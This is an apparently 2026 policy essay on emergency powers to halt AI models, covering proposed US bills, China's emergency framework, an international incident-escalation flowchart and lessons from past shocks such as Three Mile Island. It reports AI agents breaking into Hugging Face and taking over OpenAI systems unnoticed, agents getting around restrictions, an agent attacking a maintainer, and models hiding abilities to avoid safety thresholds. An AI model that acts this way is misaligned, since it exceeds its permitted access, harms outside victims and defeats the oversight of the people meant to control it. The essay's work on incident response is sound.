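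The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems that took over $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

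Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack, because it applies to systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. Even if it had, companies would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI began stopping its tests eight days after the break-in, so the government might have learned of the emergency only after it was over. The sponsors could fix both problems by covering any test whose agents reach a real outside system and shortening the deadline for incidents still in progress.

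The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also create an under secretary for AI security, who could license outside organisations to assess developers. Lieu hoped to pass his own bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

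Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could go to court, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The draft's 50-death threshold applies to harm that officials foresee, so they could act before anyone is hurt. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* could leave readers thinking that 50 people must die first.

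How likely the harm has to be matters more than the number 50. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss justified a $1 billion pause. A judge who required the disaster to be more likely than not would refuse to order that pause. On 19 July, officials would have had evidence that agents were reading OpenAI's secrets and taking over its infrastructure, but would have struggled to show that $1 billion in damage was probable. A better law would require the judge to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of a short halt.

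### What the American government can do now

In October 2026, President Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, run the government's personnel office, or oversee technology at the Pentagon. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that they have 120 days to assess the risks and recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Counted from 4 October, the deadline is 1 February 2027.

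The Force coordinates departments and advises the president, but it isn't a regulator. The Justice Department has a separate task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Justice task force's job is to organise investigations and prosecutions, which mostly come after the harm.

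For now, officials can ask a developer to stop. Clayton described one such request, made after Anthropic's agents filed visa applications with the State Department. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate because the incident was small, embarrassing and already over. A request to halt its best-selling model for a month would be a harder test of its cooperation. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have since agreed dates for setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but those controls give the government no power to stop a model.

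### China's four phases

China plans to handle AI emergencies through the system it already uses for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The first is preventing emergencies and preparing for them, and the second is monitoring for signs of one and warning people early. The third is the response itself, including rescue work, and the last is rebuilding afterwards.

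A national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. In the earlier example of the escaped agents, officials would already have a chain of command to follow.

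Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases need more technical content. They propose requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which are sets of if-then commitments triggered by dangerous capabilities. Writing the policies would be part of prevention, and testing models against their thresholds would be part of monitoring. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

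Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a similar voluntary framework. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on development or release. Both lines still depend on measured capability, so a model can avoid triggering them by hiding its abilities. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that existing Chinese rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security.

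China's government has wide powers over its technology companies but may struggle to know when to use them. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, says several agencies share the oversight and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models or logs. The government has sent officials from two agencies into AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. That is more than Washington can require, but the officials still depend on what the laboratories tell them.

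### Deciding which incidents concern other countries

A government that learns of an AI incident has to decide whether to tell anyone abroad. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart for this decision, with eight criteria and three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

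Some events trigger escalation at once, before anyone has proved harm. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Related incidents can also count as one event, so that officials don't dismiss each one separately. The table applies the criteria to the Hugging Face case on two dates, using what OpenAI knew at the time. The answers are judgements, because the framework predates the attack.

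| Criterion | 27 June: agents found moving around OpenAI's network | 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Do the rules exclude this field, as some exclude military AI? | No | No |
| 3. Did a model help with mass-casualty weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Probably not; staff could have stopped the test | Arguable; agents had acted unnoticed for days, but OpenAI could still stop them |
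| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, the sighting of 26 May | Yes, the sightings since May |
| 5. Has it done severe harm (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | No | No |
| 6. Does containing it take several countries? | No | Probably not |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No | Not as far as anyone knew |
| 8. Does a near miss reveal a failure that could happen elsewhere? | Yes | Yes |
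| Outcome | Alert | Alert, or escalate under criterion 3 |

An alert on 27 June would have been a good result, because other developers could have checked their own shared services two weeks before the break-in. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to submit the case. Gomez and colleagues call this problem detection asymmetry, meaning that developers see most dangers first and have the least incentive to report them. The July attack would be escalated immediately if "lose control" means that agents acted outside their limits without the developer's knowledge, but it would get only an alert if the phrase means that nobody could stop them.

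The researchers tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a China-linked group's use of Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries.

It did worse on harm that accumulates. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. The researchers escalated the case by grouping the images. But they report that neither this case nor one about chatbots and mental illness reached Level 4 in any one category of harm, which their severity test requires. Both escalations therefore seem to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the written scale.

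The cases the framework discards are more worrying for anyone who wants to catch early signs. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework discards this case because AI did not cause the shooting, even though an escalation system is supposed to prevent failures to pass on a warning. It also discards an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It would have been better to issue an alert marked "cause unconfirmed", since an official who waits for confirmation may lose the time to act.

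An agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code received only an alert. Nobody had identified its operator, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the agent was under control.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that slow, continuous harm should trigger an emergency when its rate changes abnormally. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That figure can't trigger an emergency every week, but a jump to 0.14% could. The same method would work for misalignment. If models got around restrictions twice as often as the month before, that would be a danger sign even if every case was trivial. Governments would need regular figures that companies all count in the same way, and they don't yet have them. Ten incidents, judged by the people who wrote the criteria, are also too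 few to show how often the flowchart would fail in practice.

### The US-China channel

An AI incident between the United States and China is the one most likely to be mistaken for an act of war. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI" instead of "AI".

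Before the November summit, the investor Stephen Wu asked what counts as an incident and who sits at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

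The November summit did not publicly settle these questions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety and keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US treasury secretary said the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this. Neither government is publicly known to have used the incident channel.

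Delo's commentary points out that no federal law requires American developers to report incidents, so Washington may have nothing to pass on even if the line works. In July, even OpenAI did not know for nine days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have traced the attack to American servers while American officials truthfully denied knowing about it.

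The denial would also be hard to believe, because a government that had ordered an attack could blame a rogue agent too. An explanation would be more convincing if it included evidence that the other side can check, such as the addresses the agents used, and an offer to cut off the traffic within the hour. The two governments could agree on such a message now and rehearse it with an invented incident. This would require little trust, and the rehearsal would show whether someone is available to answer at night.

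### Objections to emergency powers

Officials who can halt a model might use that power against a company that criticises the government or refuses a military contract. China's 2023 rules combine safety requirements with political ones. Providers of many public AI services must pass a security assessment before release, and they must uphold "core socialist values" as well as be reliable.

Anthropic's draft limits the emergency power by involving a judge, restricting its use to a short list of dangers and giving it only to the Commerce Department. Judicial review is the most valuable of these protections and need not be slow. American federal judges can already grant temporary restraining orders in emergencies without first hearing the other side. A law could also let an order take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. Giving the power to one department makes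 clear who leads, but nobody else could act if Commerce hesitated. The law could let a second department go to the same judge if Commerce had not decided within a day.

Lack of expertise is a more immediate problem. An official who can't read an AI agent's logs has to rely on the company's account of them. The main American centre for testing AI, part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Delo, while the UK AI Security Institute has almost $90 million.

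Officials can rely on outside evaluators for some of the expertise they lack. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have outside evaluators assess developers, and Anthropic's draft would require the evaluators to report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours. Truthout notes that the AI companies might pay these evaluators' salaries. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by charging developers a levy and paying the evaluators from it. Officials also don't need to fully understand a model before ordering a short halt. They can ask the developer to show, from records that the agents could not alter, that every agent has stopped. If the developer can't, officials have a good reason to act.

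The third worry is haste, since a government that reacts quickly to an ambiguous sign may do more damage than the danger would. Gruetzemacher shares this worry about the most drastic measures and says automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. The rule from the earlier section on danger signs shows how much more certain officials should be before each step. The table uses invented costs and an assumed possible loss of $10 trillion. It compares each measure with the milder one above it, and the first with doing nothing.

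| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worth it if the chance of real danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0: one developer stops its agents | $50 million | 20% | 0.0025% |
| Class 1: cloud regions and networks shut down | $20 billion | 50% | 0.67% |
| Class 2: power and computing shut down nationwide | $1 trillion | 90% | 24.5% |

For Class 2, the extra cost is $980 billion and the extra loss prevented is 40% of $10 trillion, or $4 trillion. Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold of 24.5%. Officials could therefore order the first measure on weak evidence and still demand strong evidence for the last. The objection holds for drastic measures but gives little reason to delay cheap ones. A government can ask a developer to freeze its agents for a day, collect the logs and warn power companies to watch certain addresses, then apologise the next day if it was wrong.

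Even a small halt can hurt people who depend on the model. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking developers beforehand for a list of customers who could not safely lose the model, and by requiring those customers to keep a substitute ready. Without the list, officials would have to find out what the model was running while deciding whether to switch it off.

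## Whether a warning leads to lasting rules

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would let officials halt a dangerous AI model. OpenAI had repaired its own systems after the Hugging Face attack, but this did not fix other developers' agents. A warning is much more valuable if it leads to rules for every developer, which many frightening events never do.

### When a shock changes policy

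In a 1984 book based on interviews in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments suddenly take up some problems and ignore others. He described three streams that develop mostly independently:

- The problem stream is the set of conditions that people think the government should deal with.
- The policy stream is the set of proposals that specialists have already worked out.
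- The politics stream is the public mood, election results, interest groups and who holds office.

Major change becomes possible when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so somebody has to connect the problem to a proposal while people are paying attention. Suppose a bridge collapses. If engineers already have an inspection scheme and the governor wants one, a law can pass within weeks. But if the engineers start designing it after the collapse, the governor may have moved on before they finish.

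Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, calls a shock a *focusing event* if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse is coming, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The July attack fits this definition well, but a slow rise in small acts of misconduct by AI agents would not. Birkland found that earthquakes influenced American policy more than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals to promote.

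Both theories predict that a shock produces rules mainly when proposals and supporters are ready. They are more useful before a shock, for working out which stream is missing, because afterwards it is easy to fit them to any outcome by blaming failures on the politics.

### Four shocks and the treaties that followed

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 often come up in debates about AI warning shots. They are well documented, come from different fields and had different results. The table compares them on five conditions that seem to favour an international agreement.

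| | Three Mile Island (1979) | Ozone hole (1985) | Chernobyl (1986) | COVID-19 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert international body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments' interests aligned | Little reason to act together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solution ready | For domestic reform | Yes | Yes | In part |
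| International result | No treaty | Treaty in two years | Two treaties in five months | Treaty text after more than three years of talks |

After Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents and to help with the response. The Soviet Union had said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later, so the gap in the rules was obvious. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had staff who could draft treaties. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, which gave negotiators a starting point.

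The ozone treaty had been in preparation for even longer. Chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy ozone, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers reported the hole over Antarctica, a United Nations body was already running negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont came to see a market in substitutes. After COVID-19, by contrast, governments disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. Their 2025 pandemic agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join.

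This comparison is suggestive but too limited to serve as a formula, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and four cases cover at most four of them. People also chose the cases and judged the conditions already knowing the outcomes. Some evidence also fits the pattern poorly. Governments signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole, so a clear cause may be less necessary than the comparison suggests. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps because the main treaties already existed. Governments agreed on treaties for Antarctica and outer space without waiting for a disaster in either place.

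### How Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania left a relief valve stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

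President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which found that there had been an earlier warning. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same events at higher power could have damaged the core, but the company did not send its customers new instructions before the accident in Pennsylvania.

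The power companies were already setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when the Kemeny commission reported in October. The commission's report suggested INPO as a body that could set safety standards and check that plants met them. INPO began in December, nine months after the accident. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

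INPO's inspectors visit each plant and rate it, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account. In Kingdon's terms, the accident was the problem, the navy's strict inspections were a model for the policy, and the politics came from fear of another accident. An accident at any plant might have closed every reactor in the country, so each company had a reason to care about the worst-run plant.

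INPO, a voluntary body, worked alongside binding rules and was not enough by itself. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the federal regulator had to order the plant shut in 1987 after finding that operators slept on duty. The regulator had also tightened its rules on training and emergency planning after Three Mile Island.

AI developers share some of the power companies' fear, since the July attack brought scrutiny to all of them. But American power companies mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so they would have more to lose by letting each other's engineers inspect their work.

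### What followed the July attack

OpenAI called the attack a warning shot to the company and the world. The table lists the main political events before and after it and what the attack probably contributed to each.

| Date (2026) | Event | Role of the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals the hacking ability of its Mythos model; the Trump administration becomes a gatekeeper for new models | None |
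| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | – |
| 23 July | Two representatives introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Probably affected the timing |
| 28 July | AI employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Probably added attention and signatures |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Probably one reason among several |
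| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Probably shaped the terms on hacking |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Unclear; voters had many concerns |
| 3 December | The companies accept the accord's first deadlines | Indirect |
| 4 December | Congress has three major frontier AI bills before it and has passed none | Added urgency |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the April and June events. In April, a capability result alone changed how the administration treated new models, although nobody had been hurt.

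The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had 1,224, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies had endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Nate Soares complained that its wording played down the danger. The Decoder reports that one signatory, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, did not know what form the tools should take, and that another, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, would prefer developers to design them voluntarily first.

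The attack probably didn't prompt the letter, although the letter came out only a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter is about AI systems that build their successors and does not mention the attack, and Anthropic had made a similar request in June. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

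In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Trump rejected guardrails within days. He said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to another Axios report.

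The lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws had also asked frontier developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. They thought such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### The accord and the bills

Two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The summer's incidents closely match that description. But the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses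 the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Kingdon's theory explains this result fairly well. The problem was obvious and outside audits were a familiar proposal, but the president opposed binding rules, so the companies got the version he would accept. The scheme is much weaker than INPO because each company hires its own auditor, no common inspector compares the companies, and no federal safety regulator backs it.

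Follow-up on the accord has continued, though. In October, the president's Super Intelligence Force backed its demand for incident reports with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). CNA reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are the first real test of whether the companies will keep to the accord they signed.

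Binding rules have come mainly from states, and the most important, the reporting laws in California and New York, predate the attack. Illinois will require audits, but the lawyer Tam says they may not start until 2028, while The Paypers reports a 2027 start.

Many proposals were already under way in Congress. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), a guide to that bill, was published six days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the bill's sponsors had probably begun drafting it before they heard of the attack. Anthropic developed its draft bill from a framework it published in June, according to Baker Botts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

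The bills became stronger in the autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with two new proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029.

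The attack was only one reason for the new bills. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy had angered both parties. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had not agreed on which ideas to put in a final law or whether it should override state rules.

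The politics stream remains the obstacle. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would therefore need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, unless the president changes his mind. The attack seems to have sped up existing proposals and made some of them stricter, but four and a half months later it had not produced a binding federal law.

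### How a warning can make things worse

Some shocks push governments in the wrong direction. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The public saw that a rocket able to lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead, although a US admiral dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Within a year, Congress had created NASA and approved a large education spending programme. By 1959, the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its pre-Sputnik level.

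Much of this spending did good. But the shock also fed fears of a "missile gap", and the United States built more missiles to close it. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. Sputnik fits Kingdon's theory as well as Chernobyl does. Scientists and military planners had wanted more money for years, so the proposals ready in 1957 were for going faster.

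An AI incident could have the same effect, because an agent that can hack a company also shows what a rival's agents might do. At the signing of the safety accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Axios reports that American developers and officials fear a slowdown would give China the lead.

Warnings can also encourage secrecy, since companies may fear the consequences of a candid report. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. To avoid discouraging disclosure, Democrats could direct the harshest questions at companies that stayed silent.

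Another danger is that people respond to a warning by fixing a different problem. *If Anyone Builds It*'s online supplement argues that if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, developers might say they need to build a better AI quickly to defend against the next one. It adds that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. Public concern about AI may be leading to a similar mismatch. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. Those measures may help with local water and electricity bills, but they would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet.

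People may also get used to incidents. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people perceived climate change as more serious when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a gradual temperature curve. Similarly, a yearly statement of whether any AI agent had entered an outsider's system without permission might keep people more concerned than a slowly rising count of incidents would. Americans don't seem to have become indifferent so far, though. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

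### What to prepare before the next warning

The usual reply to these worries is that preparing proposals in advance makes a bad reaction less likely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good, but he signed the July letter because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The guidelines that existed before Chernobyl support his preference for planning.

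But preparation also helps people with bad plans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks as an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with them. People who want a careful response to an AI incident therefore also need to prepare answers to the rival proposals they expect, such as a secret national race.

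Measures drafted in advance should be small enough to pass separately. A state could prepare a one-page amendment that extends its reporting law to cover control incidents in which nobody was hurt. Officials could start writing the technical standards for larger bills before those bills pass, which might shorten a delay like the SAFE AI Act's 18 months. To reduce the risk of a race, some measures should take effect only when other countries adopt the same limits and everyone can check compliance. The tools requested in "Pacing the Frontier" would make such measures more credible.

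*Agreed facts* have to be published while people are still paying attention. The outside investigators published their findings on the July attack 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, when the Kill Switch bill and the employees' letter were already public. Developers and governments could agree now that a named body will publish a short statement within three days of a serious incident. It would cover which models took part, what they did, whom they affected and whether they had stopped. Investigators could explain the causes later.

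*Trusted messengers* are people whom both parties believe and who don't profit from the answer. AI executives know the most about their models, but they profit from selling them. INPO set a good example by choosing a nuclear submariner, who had relevant experience and whom power companies could hardly dismiss as an opponent of nuclear energy. For AI, two people who disagree might be more persuasive. If Heidy Khlaaf, who blames negligence for the July attack, and Ajeya Cotra, who fears a takeover, jointly recommended a containment rule, a sceptical senator could not easily dismiss it as the view of one camp.

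*Channels to decision-makers* have begun to appear. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to work on bills and to act as a rapid-response group after incidents, using its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong and inform Congress. It could rehearse this with an invented incident. An adviser would phone in the morning with the first facts, and by evening the members should have heard from someone who had read the agents' logs and have a short bill to consider.
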